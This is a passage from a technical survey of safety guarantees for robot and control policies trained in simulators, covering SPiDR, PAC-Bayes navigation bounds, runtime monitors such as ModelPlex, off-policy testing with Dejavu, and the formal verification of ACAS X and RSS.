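D is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the total variation distance, it stays small when the robot stops a millimetre from the predicted spot. L limits how fast the policy's expected future cost can change as the state changes, so an error of D in the next state shifts that expected cost by at most L × D. Summing these errors over all steps, with discounting, gives the factor γ/(1 − γ).

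The average is over the simulators and the states and actions that the policy visits in them, so errors elsewhere don't affect it, as in CAP's version of the lemma.

L is a single number for all states, so the most sensitive state determines it. For the delivery robot, moving a centimetre at the top of the stairs can change the fall risk from 0 to 1, so L is at least 100 per metre. With γ = 0.99, an average error of a tenth of a millimetre per step then adds 0.99 to the bound on the fall risk, which makes the bound nearly vacuous. To add less than 0.01, the average error would have to be about a thousandth of a millimetre per step.

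SPiDR, which stands for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", uses the bound to make uncertain actions look more costly. At each step it replaces the cost c(s, a) with

c(s, a) + (γL/(1 − γ)) × largest distance between any simulator and reality at (s, a).

If a policy's penalised cost, averaged over the simulators, is within the limit, the theorem guarantees that its real cost is too. The proof is short because the penalised cost is at least the right-hand side of the bound. The theorem requires the distance to be finite and L to exist, but the real environment need not be one of the simulators. This is an advantage over robust constrained MDPs, whose guarantees hold only if the real environment is in the uncertainty set.

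The penalty is larger than the bound requires, because adding up the penalties over all steps already produces a factor of 1/(1 − γ). In the example with two actions, L is 100 and the distance is 0.05, so the penalised cost of the safe action B is 544.5. This is ten times the limit, so no policy qualifies. Without the extra factor, the cost would be 54.45, exactly the limit. As and colleagues assume that at least one policy qualifies, and say that otherwise the engineers need a better simulator or safe learning on the real system.

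### From the theorem to a working penalty

Nobody can compute this penalty, because it contains the distance to the real environment. SPiDR therefore uses the disagreement among simulators as a substitute. At each step, n simulators with independently drawn parameters predict the next state from the same state and action. The disagreement v(s, a) is the variance of these predictions, summed over all the state variables, and the penalised cost becomes

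c(s, a) + λv(s, a),

where λ is a weight that the engineers choose.

In a study by As and colleagues, simulators of a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright, where a small push in either direction changes what happens next. An error in a parameter that nobody varied would probably also do the most damage there, so there is some reason to expect disagreement to show where model errors matter most. But, as with ensembles of learned networks, disagreement can't reveal an error that all the simulators share.

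A second theorem connects the disagreement to the real distance. With high probability,

largest distance ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where ε limits how far both reality and each individual simulator are from the mixture of all the simulators. The measure here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the theorem doesn't cover events that are impossible in every simulator, such as the open fire door.

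Adding simulators doesn't shrink the term C₂ε. A large enough λ can compensate, since the theorem also assumes that the predictions always have some minimum spread, but working out how large requires knowing ε. The terms with n are also a problem, because the proof assumes a finite number of states and its constants grow with that number. For 1,000 states, 95% confidence and n = 8, the third term alone is about 32 times the largest possible distance. Reducing it to that distance would take about 37,000 simulators at every step. For robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously, the theorem gives a reason to try the method but no usable number.

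The two-action example shows how much can depend on λ. Its simulators are identical, but each is random, so their predictions still vary. The variance is 0.2475 for action A and 0.25 for action B, so the penalty hardly distinguishes between them. If λ is below 19.8, the planner still takes A some of the time and breaks the real limit. If λ is above 19.8, no policy qualifies. The right value depends on the real error of 0.05, which can't be learned from the simulators.

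In practice, As and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ by experiment. They recorded the typical size of v during training and picked a range of weights that made the penalty about as large as the cost. Then they tried the largest weight on the real robot and lowered it until the real cost came close to the limit. If the initial weight is large enough, the first deployment is safe and later trials only improve performance, but deciding whether it is large enough requires judging the quality of the simulator. Lowering the weight until the cost approaches the limit also leaves little margin for later changes in the environment.

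Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that the guarantee concerns the training procedure and does not certify an individual policy in its actual environment.

### SPiDR on a car and a quadruped

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two robots. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions counted for more. A four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every time step in which a joint entered the outer part of its range, where the legs can hit each other. They ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1.

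On both robots, domain randomization stayed within the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it in both. On the car, domain randomization also did worse at the task, because the car drove too fast and overshot the target. On the quadruped, the two methods lost about the same reward in the transfer, so SPiDR's caution caused no visible extra loss. The result was the same when As and colleagues repeated the quadruped experiment with a different learning algorithm.

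They also tried the simpler remedy of planning against a stricter limit, this time on the car, training with limits of 7.5 and 0 in simulation. The real cost fell but stayed above the real limit, partly because the algorithm couldn't find a policy with zero cost. A stricter limit in effect applies the same penalty everywhere, even where the simulator is accurate.

RAMU, a rival method designed to be robust to model errors, followed the commands in only about 12% of the quadruped trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed all of its trials without a fall. This is limited evidence against robust methods, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with default settings, and As and colleagues think it might have transferred better with domain randomization. The two methods did about equally well on simulated benchmarks, except in the driving task.

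The simulated experiments covered six tasks: balancing a pole, controlling three kinds of walking or running robot, steering around hazards, and driving. In most of them, the test simulator varied a parameter that had been constant in training, such as the length of the pole or the friction of the floor. The gap was harder to handle in driving, because the training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six tasks and was the only method to do so in driving. The driving result is the best evidence that disagreement about known parameters can compensate for missing physics, at least when the missing physics makes the same manoeuvres risky.

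In three of the tasks, As and colleagues also varied the number of simulators n from 1 to 128. With 8 or more, the cost stayed within the limit in all three tasks, and adding more had little effect on the reward. With up to 32 simulators, training took only slightly longer than with ordinary domain randomization. So the method works with thousands of times fewer simulators than the theorem requires, which again suggests that the theorem doesn't explain the success.

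A successful trial shows that the chosen weight was large enough for one robot, task and floor. It doesn't show that λv exceeds the scaled distance at every state and action, because a policy can meet the limit if errors cancel or if the penalty is too small only in places it rarely visits. As and colleagues could check the assumption more directly in the simulated tasks, where the test environment is known. The penalty that a policy collected was larger than the difference between its training and test costs in all six tasks, although the margin was close to zero for the walking humanoid.

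The number of trials also limits the conclusion. Ten trials without a fall show with 95% confidence only that a policy's fall rate is below 26%. This is enough to distinguish SPiDR from a method that falls most of the time, but not nearly enough to show that it keeps its fall rate within a limit of 1%.

### A proven safety rate in real rooms

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) compares the proven minimum safety rate of its policies with their safety rates in simulation and on a robot. The robot has to cross a furnished room using a camera, without a map. A trip counts as safe if the robot doesn't hit anything, and as successful if it also reaches its target.

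Training has two stages. In the first, called "Sim", the robot uses simulators with random furniture to learn one policy for reaching the target and a backup policy for avoiding obstacles, with a safety filter that switches between them. In the second, called "Lab", it practises in a more realistic simulator with 1,000 room layouts. Training produces a distribution of policies, from which the robot draws one for each trip.

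The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds how well something learned from examples will do on new ones. The safety rate in new rooms is at least the rate in the 1,000 practice rooms minus an allowance. The allowance grows as the Lab stage changes the distribution of policies more and shrinks as the number of practice rooms increases. The guarantee requires no description of the rooms or limits on how they vary, but the new rooms must come from the same distribution as the practice rooms.

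| Method | Proven minimum safety | Safety in new simulated rooms | Safety in real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.867 |
| PAC-Bayes without the backup policy | 0.304 | 0.367 | 0.433 |
| SQRL, a method with no proven bound | – | 0.713 | 0.667 |

The real trials consisted of three trips at each of ten locations in a Princeton University building. With the full method, 26 of the 30 trips were safe and 23 were successful. The other three safe trips ended unfinished in the same cluttered room, where the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the middle. The safety rate was higher than in simulation, but the success rate was slightly lower, at 0.767 compared with 0.786, so comparing only success rates would have suggested that the simulator was a little too optimistic.

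Both rates with a proven minimum were above that minimum. But even if the 30 trips were independent, 26 safe trips would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 69% to 96%, so the trials can't show whether the simulated figure of 79% was too low or too high. The three methods rank in the same order in simulation and reality.

The theorem doesn't apply to the real rooms, because they weren't drawn from the distribution of simulated rooms. Hsu and colleagues chose real locations with furniture and difficulty similar to the Lab rooms, so the trials tested the transfer from simulated to real rooms under favourable conditions. The guaranteed minimum held in these trials, but it is modest. A minimum success rate of 0.708 allows a collision on 29% of trips, and the robot collided on 13%.

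### Predicting safety with a video model

Physics simulators need a detailed model of every object, which is slow to build and difficult for soft objects or people. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team used a video generator instead. They trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings to predict what four cameras will see if the robot makes a given sequence of movements. The policy acts on the generated images in place of real camera images.

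The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on a two-armed robot, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks, such as putting a bar into a lunch bag. The video model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower success rates the most. For the best policy, unfamiliar soft toys on the table mattered least and an unfamiliar object to pick up mattered most, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86.

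There are no such rates for safety. The team edited hazards into images of the table and looked for dangerous behaviour in the generated videos. In one video, the robot followed the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop that had a pair of scissors lying on it. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things.

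Testing in generated scenes is useful for finding faults, because letting a generated robot touch a generated hand is safer than trying it with real ones. But the team doesn't report how often a predicted danger failed to occur, or how often the robot was dangerous in a scene that the model had predicted to be safe. The second rate matters more for a guarantee, and measuring it would mean running the real robot in hazardous scenes that the model had predicted to be safe. Although the model underestimates success rates, it may not overestimate danger, since a clumsy generated robot might fail to pick up a knife that the real one would pick up.

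The episodes last eight seconds, and the team says that generating consistent video for a minute or more is an unsolved problem. The model also struggles to simulate contact with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another. A planner that searched for high scores in this model could exploit such errors, as the Doom controller did. The team avoids most of this risk by using the model only to evaluate existing policies.

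### When the robot doesn't follow its commands

Part of the sim-to-real gap comes from how the robot itself is modeled. Engineers often train a policy on a simplified model in which the robot carries out commands instantly, and rely on a low-level controller to execute them. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies a four-rotor drone whose policy chooses a thrust and a tilt. In the simplified model, the drone reaches the chosen tilt immediately, while the full model includes the time this takes.

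If the policy stays in the safe region with probability at least 1 − δ in the simplified model, then in the full model the probability is at least

1 − δ − (L/(1 − α)) × (e₀ + βD).

The initial error in the tilt is e₀, α is the share of the error that remains after each step, and β is the error added per unit of change in the command. D is the total amount by which the commanded tilt changes during the flight, and L limits how much an error in the tilt changes the distribution of the next position. Suppose L is 0.02 per degree, α and β are both 0.5, e₀ is 0 and δ is 0.01. Each degree of commanded change then lowers the guaranteed probability by 0.02, so the bound is vacuous after a total of 50 degrees. A drone that weaves between obstacles could reach that total quickly.

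Unlike the distance in SPiDR's theorem, α and β are properties of the controller, which engineers can test by itself, without flying near an obstacle. Better tracking improves the guarantee, and in Rabiei and colleagues' drone experiments, the policy's safety did depend on how well the controller followed its commands. But the guarantee assumes that the simplified model is exactly right whenever the tilt is right, and an unmodelled gust of wind would break that assumption even with a perfect controller.

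*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) tests a planner that uses a model to calculate how a robot can reach its goal without entering an unsafe state. In tests before the hardware runs, rare violations of the planner's assumptions led to occasional collisions. A real quadruped then completed a course with each of two walking controllers, taking 17.9 seconds with a learned controller and 58.6 seconds with a model-based one that was worse at following speed commands. The planner had enough margin for the weaker controller on that course, but one course is little evidence of how rare the violations are elsewhere.

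Engineers can also add protection that doesn't depend on the training simulator. In *Dex-One2Many* (2026), a robot hand learns to handle objects in simulators with varied masses and friction. The policy outputs only target speeds for the palm and fingertips. A separate controller turns these into joint movements and enforces speed limits and collision constraints, which engineers can change without retraining. In one run on the physical robot, these constraints prevented a hardware failure. They rely mainly on the robot's geometry, which is much easier to measure than the friction between a fingertip and an object. But the controller can avoid an obstacle only if it has the obstacle's location.

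## Testing the guarantee against data from the real environment

Engineers who don't trust a world model can compare it with real observations or avoid using it. While the system operates, a runtime monitor checks that observations still agree with the model used in the proof. Before a new policy is deployed, a statistical test can use records of an older policy in the same environment to estimate how well the new one would perform there.

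### From a proof to a monitor

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a safety proof about a model into a formula that a computer can check at every control step. Its running example is a water tank that holds m litres. A controller measures the level x and sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. In the model, the controller may drain the tank at up to 1 litre per second or fill it at up to (m − x)/ε litres per second. Filling at that rate can't overfill the tank before the controller runs again, and the level provably stays between 0 and m.

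The proof carries over to a real tank if the model could have produced everything the tank does. So for each pair of successive measurements, the relevant question is whether the model has any run that leads from the first to the second. Answering it directly would take too long, because the model contains loops and differential equations. A theorem prover therefore simplifies the question in advance, and the conditions that it can't settle without measurements become the monitor. If x is the old level, x⁺ the new one, f⁺ the flow and t⁺ the time since the controller last ran, the conditions are

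- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε (the controller chose a permitted flow);
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ (the level changed as the model predicts);
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε (the controller ran on time);
- x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts at a safe level and every pair of measurements meets these conditions, the level is safe at every measurement. This is because the model allows each step, so the whole history is a run of the model, and the original proof covers all such runs. The controller on the real tank can be unverified, since the monitor checks its choices too.

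Monitoring the level alone would be simpler, but an alarm that goes off when the level passes m comes after the tank has overflowed.

Real measurements never fit an equation exactly, so this monitor would raise constant false alarms. Engineers can instead prove safety for a looser model and derive the monitor from that. Suppose the level sensor can be wrong by up to u, the real flow can exceed the chosen flow by up to a factor of d, and the clock can run slow by up to a fraction c. The highest permitted flow is then (1 − c)(m − x − u)/(dε), where x is now the measured level. With half a litre of room and ε = 1, the exact model permits 0.5 litres per second, while the looser model with u = 0.05, d = 1.1 and c = 0.01 permits only about 0.4. As with a cost limit, tolerating model error reduces performance.

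*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors show only part of the state. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the chain of proofs down to the program that runs on the robot. Safety then depends only on how faithful the model of the physical environment is, and monitors check this at runtime. They tried the result on commodity robot hardware.

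### Late alarms and fallbacks

The monitor described so far detects a deviation only after it has happened. If the tank has room for 0.5 litres, the controller chooses a flow of 0.5 litres per second, and the valve lets in 20% more, the tank will be 0.1 litres over its maximum at the next measurement, one second later. The monitor will correctly raise an alarm, but too late to prevent this.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor. Before each action, it checks whether any deviation up to a stated bound could make the next state unsafe, and if so, a verified fallback action replaces the controller's choice. With a bound of 20%, the monitor would reject any flow above 0.42 litres per second. The engineers have to supply the bound. Mitsch and Platzer point out that if reality can depart from the model by any amount between two measurements, no controller can guarantee safety.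 The method still assumes that the model will not be wrong by more than a known amount before the next check, which is a weaker assumption than that the model is right.

The fallback usually depends on the model as well. Suppose that in the delivery robot's model it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second. On the slippery floor by the stairwell, it brakes only half as hard. The robot starts to brake 0.6 metres from the edge. A tenth of a second later, its speed is 0.95 metres per second instead of the predicted 0.9, and the monitor raises an alarm. By then the edge is 0.5 metres away and the robot needs 0.9 metres to stop. The obvious fallback is to brake, but the robot is already braking and will still go over the edge.

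*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex as a way to transfer a safety proof rigorously from a model to a real system. That description is fair when the real system's deviations from the model stay within the bound. For larger deviations, the monitor still warns as early as the measurements allow, but no safe action may remain.

### Learning agents whose verified model is wrong

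A verified controller often permits many actions, and a learning agent can find out which of them work best. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer restrict the agent to verified actions as long as the last observed step agrees with the model. If it doesn't, the agent may take any action until the observations fit the model again. They reason that the restriction came from a proof about the model, so it has no justification once the model turns out to be wrong. The safety theorem applies only to environments that the model describes accurately, so it guarantees nothing after an observation contradicts the model.

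The test used a simulated car that had to follow another car without hitting it or losing it. When the model was accurate, the agent's policy after 100,000 training steps crashed from none of the 12,848 starting states, while an ordinary learner's policy crashed from 10,492. But the agent's policy lost the lead car from 12,375 of those states and followed it steadily from only the other 473, though that was still better than the ordinary learner's 72.

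In a second experiment, a disturbance moved the cars two units closer together on 5% of steps. The agent's policy now crashed from 5 starting states, compared with 10,561 for the ordinary learner. When Fulton and Platzer raised the disturbance level to 50%, the number of crashes rose to 41, or to 34 if the agent received a reward for returning to conditions that the model describes.

These results are encouraging for brief disturbances, after which the model is accurate again. A lasting error is harder. If a car's brakes are permanently weaker than they are in the model, the alarm will keep going off, and the agent will have to learn by trial and error in traffic.

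Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, address lasting errors with a set of models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent takes only actions that every remaining model allows, and discards a model when an observation contradicts it. For example, the delivery robot might have one model in which it brakes at 1 metre per second squared and another, for waxed floors, with braking at 0.5. With half a metre to stop in, the first model allows a speed of 1 metre per second and the second 0.71. The robot keeps to 0.71 until it has braked somewhere harmless and ruled out the waxed-floor model.

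Under the theorem, the agent is always safe if the starting set contains an accurate model and there is always some action that all the remaining models permit. No observation can contradict the accurate model, so the agent never discards it and never takes an action that it forbids. A variant of the agent picks safe actions to tell the models apart. If such an action exists in every state for every wrong model, this variant eventually discards all the wrong models.

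Fulton and Platzer tested the new agent on the car-following task, with the acceleration multiplied by an unknown factor that stayed the same throughout each episode. The agent never crashed in 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method crashed 204 times.

Like ActSafe's guarantee, this one fails if none of the models in the set is correct. Fulton and Platzer provide tools that modify a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance to the equations or letting a stationary obstacle move in a circle, but someone still has to think of the right modification. If the floor is more slippery than either of the robot's models allows, data from the first time the robot brakes may rule out both. The published algorithm then has no model left for checking actions, so it permits all of them, as the 2018 method does after an alarm. An operator would probably prefer the robot to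 stop and call for help.

### Testing a new policy on old data

Dejavu, a method that Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, gives a safety guarantee that does not rely on a world model. It assumes that a safe baseline policy is already running in the real environment and that a simulator has produced a candidate to replace it. Trying out the candidate could cause the accidents that the test is meant to prevent, so Dejavu uses records of the baseline to estimate how safe the candidate is.

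Suppose the delivery robot's baseline policy takes the short route on 10% of trips and the candidate would take it on 50%. Each recorded short-route trip then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each long-route trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. If 1,000 recorded trips include two falls, both on the short route, the candidate's estimated risk of a fall is 2 × 5/1,000 = 0.01 per trip. This estimate is correct if the risk is 0.02 on the short route and zero on the long one.

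These ratios are called importance weights. For a policy that makes many decisions, the weight at each step is the product of the ratios for all actions so far. The environment's transition probabilities cancel out of the weight because they affect the probability of a sequence in the same way under both policies. The estimate is therefore the same whether the robot's model puts the risk of a fall at 0.001 or at zero.

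However, multiplying the probability ratios can produce huge weights. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the baseline to take each of 100 recorded actions, the final weight is about 13,800, and a few such records can dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess capped the weights at about 2.7 in their experiments and trained candidates to stay close to the baseline.

A guarantee needs more than an estimate, so Dejavu computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's real cost and deploys the candidate when the bound is within the limit. Collecting more data after that point would be wasteful. But an ordinary confidence bound is valid only for an amount of data chosen in advance, because checking after every batch gives many chances to stop when the data look safe by luck.

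Dejavu's bound comes from an imaginary bet that the candidate's mean cost is below some value m. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and each recorded trip multiplies it by

1 + λ(m − Y),

where Y is the trip's weighted cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ is a stake chosen before the trip. If the true mean is m or more, the bet is at best fair, and the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however long the betting continues. With α = 0.05 and m set to the cost limit, the test can stop and deploy the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 20.

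The simulator must not use the current baseline's records to train or choose the candidate, since that would bring back the selection effect.

### A failure budget for endless updates

Dejavu divides a fixed total failure probability, α, among its successive baselines. The first baseline gets half of α for testing its possible successors, the second gets a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many updates follow. If each update were allowed a failure probability of up to 5%, the bound on the total would reach 100%, and so become vacuous, after 20 updates.

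The allowance would soon be tiny, so when a test leads to deployment, its allowance carries over to the next baseline. This is valid because the guarantee is about whether an unsafe policy is ever deployed. If the candidate was safe, the test didn't use up its allowance, and if it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed and later mistakes don't matter. In a long run of successful updates, the allowance approaches 65% of α instead of zero. When a candidate fails its test, the next candidate can use the same records.

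The resulting theorem bounds the probability that at least one policy in the sequence exceeds the cost limit. The bound is α plus the probability that the first policy was unsafe. In the experiments these were 0.075 and 0.025, so the bound was 0.1.

A bad simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but the test needs more recorded trips because such a simulator tends to produce candidates with little or no real slack. The number of trips needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the slack, and can grow with the inverse square if the weighted costs vary a lot. A candidate that is actually over the limit has negative slack, so it can pass only through the bad luck that the budget covers. If the simulator is too poor to produce a candidate that passes, the old policy stays in service.

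### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. A running robot had to stay below 3.21 metres per second, a second robot had to reach a goal without entering hazard zones, and a third agent had to cross a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. The "real" environments were also simulations, and the training simulators were too optimistic by comparison. On the lake, for example, a move succeeded half the time in training but only 30–40% of the time in the "real" environment.

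The study compared Dejavu with three other methods. SPiDR trains in varied simulators, with a penalty for disagreement among them, and deploys without a test. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) learns directly in the real environment and bounds only how far each update can exceed the cost limit. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), from 2015, also tests candidates on data recorded from a baseline policy, but it fixes the amount of data in advance and its guarantee covers each test separately. At the 7.5% chance of error allowed per test here, the combined bound exceeds 100% after 14 tests and no longer guarantees anything.

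| Method | Real steps used, running robot | Cost limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | 9.57 million | Met | Highest of the three safe methods |
| SPiDR | None, apart from tuning | Met | Lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI | 9.86 million | Met | Hardly improved |
| CPO | 10 million | Often broken | Highest |

The pattern was the same in all three tasks. SPiDR's figure of zero makes it look better than it is, because Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight by trying four or five values in versions of the real environment. Dejavu needed no such tuning. HCPI's poor result may be due more to its candidates than to its test. Those candidates came from a single learning step on 64 recorded episodes, while each of Dejavu's candidates trained for 4.1 million simulated steps.

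Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm a failure rate of 10%. Even if none of the 20 runs for a task had ever deployed an unsafe policy, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 14%.

A bigger gap between the theorem and the experiments is that the theorem requires the weights never to reach the cap, because capping a weight makes the candidate look safer than it is. In the experiments, the cap removed on average 20% of the weight for the running robot, 8% in the hazard task and 2% on the lake. If it removed 20% at every step, the running robot's real cost could exceed the estimate by up to 20, four times the limit. The true error was evidently much smaller, since Tangri and Calliess measured the cost of the deployed policies separately. But the evidence that these policies were safe comes from those measurements, not from the theorem.

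### What the methods assume instead

Monitors and tests on old data make fewer demands on the world model, but they have demands of their own.

- Dejavu needs a safe policy to start with. If nobody can prove that the first policy is safe, the operator has to run it and count the costs, which means accepting the risk of those first trips.
- The environment must not change between the recorded trips and the new policy's use. Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics as a limitation. A monitor is better here, since it checks every step afresh.
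- Someone has to measure the costs. If the robot's records include falls but not the people it frightened into stepping aside, the test can't limit how often that happens.
- The old policy must sometimes do what the new one would do. If the baseline never takes the short route, its records contain no information about the risk there, and no weight can supply it.
- A monitor needs sensors for the relevant variables and a fallback that is still safe when the alarm goes off.

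The statistical test needs a lot of data when accidents are rare. The first test in Dejavu's experiments had an allowance of about 0.019. With that allowance and the same cap on the weights, the delivery robot would need about 2,200 recorded trips without a fall to show that a candidate's risk is below 0.01, even if the candidate behaved exactly like the baseline. To show that the risk is below one in a million, it would need nearly 22 million trips.

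Keeping the average cost within the limit is not enough when an accident is irreversible. The estimate for the short route was accurate because two robots had already fallen down the stairs. A monitor can sometimes prevent such an accident, but only if a smaller deviation happens first and leaves enough time for the fallback.

Neither approach helps much with an event that has never happened before. If the cleaners prop open the fire door for the first time next Friday, none of the 2,200 trips will include an open door, and the records will no longer describe the robot's environment. A monitor might not react either. Mitsch and Platzer prove that their monitors remain correct when variables that don't matter to the model or its safety condition change freely, such as the temperature of the water in the tank. That is sensible for temperature, but if the model leaves out the fire door, the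 door can also change freely without the monitor reacting, and the robot's speed and position could match the model until its front wheels left the floor.

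## Verified systems in service and the dispute over advanced AI

Engineers have applied safety proofs to aircraft, cars and computer networks, and the results show where such proofs tend to fail. The aircraft case is closest to the agents in the theorems because its proof covers a planner that uses an MDP.

### A planner that advises pilots

ACAS X is an aircraft collision avoidance system developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP, with probabilities for each aircraft climbing, descending or turning. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The model gives this a large penalty and gives each advisory to the pilot a small one, because needless advisories are disruptive. A computer solved the MDP in advance for a grid of situations and stored the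 scores in a table. In flight, the system interpolates between the nearest grid points and picks the advisory with the best score, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

The table is too large to verify directly. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead wrote a second model, in which the aircraft move continuously according to equations of motion. For each advisory, they derived a safe region. If the other aircraft (the intruder) is in that region and the pilot follows the advisory, no near collision can occur.

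For an advisory to climb, the derivation starts from the lowest flight path that still counts as following it. The pilot accelerates upwards at a rate a until the aircraft reaches the required climb rate v, and then holds that rate. If the initial climb rate is u, the height gained after t seconds is

- ut + at²/2 while the aircraft is still accelerating;
- vt − (v − u)²/(2a) after that.

A pilot who follows the advisory is always on or above this path. An intruder is therefore safe if, at every moment, it is more than 100 feet below the path or more than 500 feet to the side. Jeannin and colleagues proved this with a theorem prover for all parameter values.

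The proof assumes that the pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds, accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more, and keeps following the advisory. If the system strengthens an earlier advisory, the proof assumes that the pilot reacts within 3 seconds and accelerates at a third of gravity. It also assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn, and the system knows all positions and speeds exactly.

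The proof's guarantee depends heavily on the pilot's reaction time. Suppose an aircraft in level flight is 20 seconds from an intruder at the same altitude and receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft will be at least 461 feet higher when the two meet. Until the pilot reacts, however, the model allows the aircraft to accelerate downward at up to a third of gravity. With a 3-second delay, the guaranteed gain is only 174 feet. With a 5-second delay, the aircraft could end up 143 feet lower than it started, so the proof can't rule out a near collision.

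Jeannin and colleagues compared the safe regions with the July 2014 version of the table, assuming an immediate reaction. They examined 4,461,600 head-on situations in which the system had not yet given an advisory. The table's choice failed the safety condition in 44,306 of them, about 1%. The intruder was already too close for any advisory to help in 11,524 of these cases, but in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have been provably safe.

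A follow-up paper, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), covered all 648.6 billion grid points of the next version, with a reaction time of 3 seconds. About 15 billion points (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's choice was not provably safe and another would have been better. With an immediate reaction, the share was 2.4%.

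In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 4,000 feet away horizontally, 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If neither changed course, they would cross in altitude well before they met and pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off, the intruder descends to the same height and the two nearly collide about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced this to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving it.

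Many of the other counterexamples are probably false alarms, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, while the real system can strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later. The 97.7% figure includes situations in which no advisory would help, and some grid points occur in flight far more often than others, so it is not a safety rate. The comparison also left out the corrections that the system makes in flight, for example near the ground, and situations that fall between grid points.

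The comparison could reveal the timing error because the second model did not share it. Earlier researchers had analysed an MDP based on the one used to produce the table, and Jeannin and colleagues point out that this approach inherits many of the table's assumptions. But the second model also takes the pilot's reaction time and acceleration from the ACAS X design work, so if real pilots react more slowly than the designers believed, both models are wrong in the same way and comparing them won't reveal the error.

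Pilots have also ignored advisories altogether. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, although both had TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X. One crew followed its TCAS advisory to descend, while the other followed an air traffic controller's order to descend and ignored its advisory to climb. A theorem that assumes pilots follow their advisories doesn't apply to that encounter, even if its equations of motion are accurate.

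Later proofs relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* accounts for later advisories. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may change course at the worst possible moment. They prove that from certain regions the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a near collision. They still have to limit the intruder's acceleration, because no strategy is safe against an aircraft that can outmanoeuvre one's own. Their theorem shows only that a safe way of following an advisory exists, whereas the 2015 theorem covers every way.

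Since March 2025, EU law has allowed large aircraft to carry ACAS Xa, the version for ordinary crewed aircraft, instead of the current TCAS, as FlightGlobal reported. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, justified this in a draft of the regulation on the grounds that ACAS Xa had been shown to be equivalent to TCAS in European airspace. The proofs helped improve the design, but regulators did not have to rely on them alone.

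### Assumptions about other drivers

A self-driving car has the same difficulty with other people, and has it all the time. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), turns some rules of careful driving into formulas. The best known gives the smallest safe gap to the car in front:

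gap = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w is the speed of the front car. In the worst case, the front car brakes at B. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at a, and then brakes at b or harder. The first three terms are the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels.

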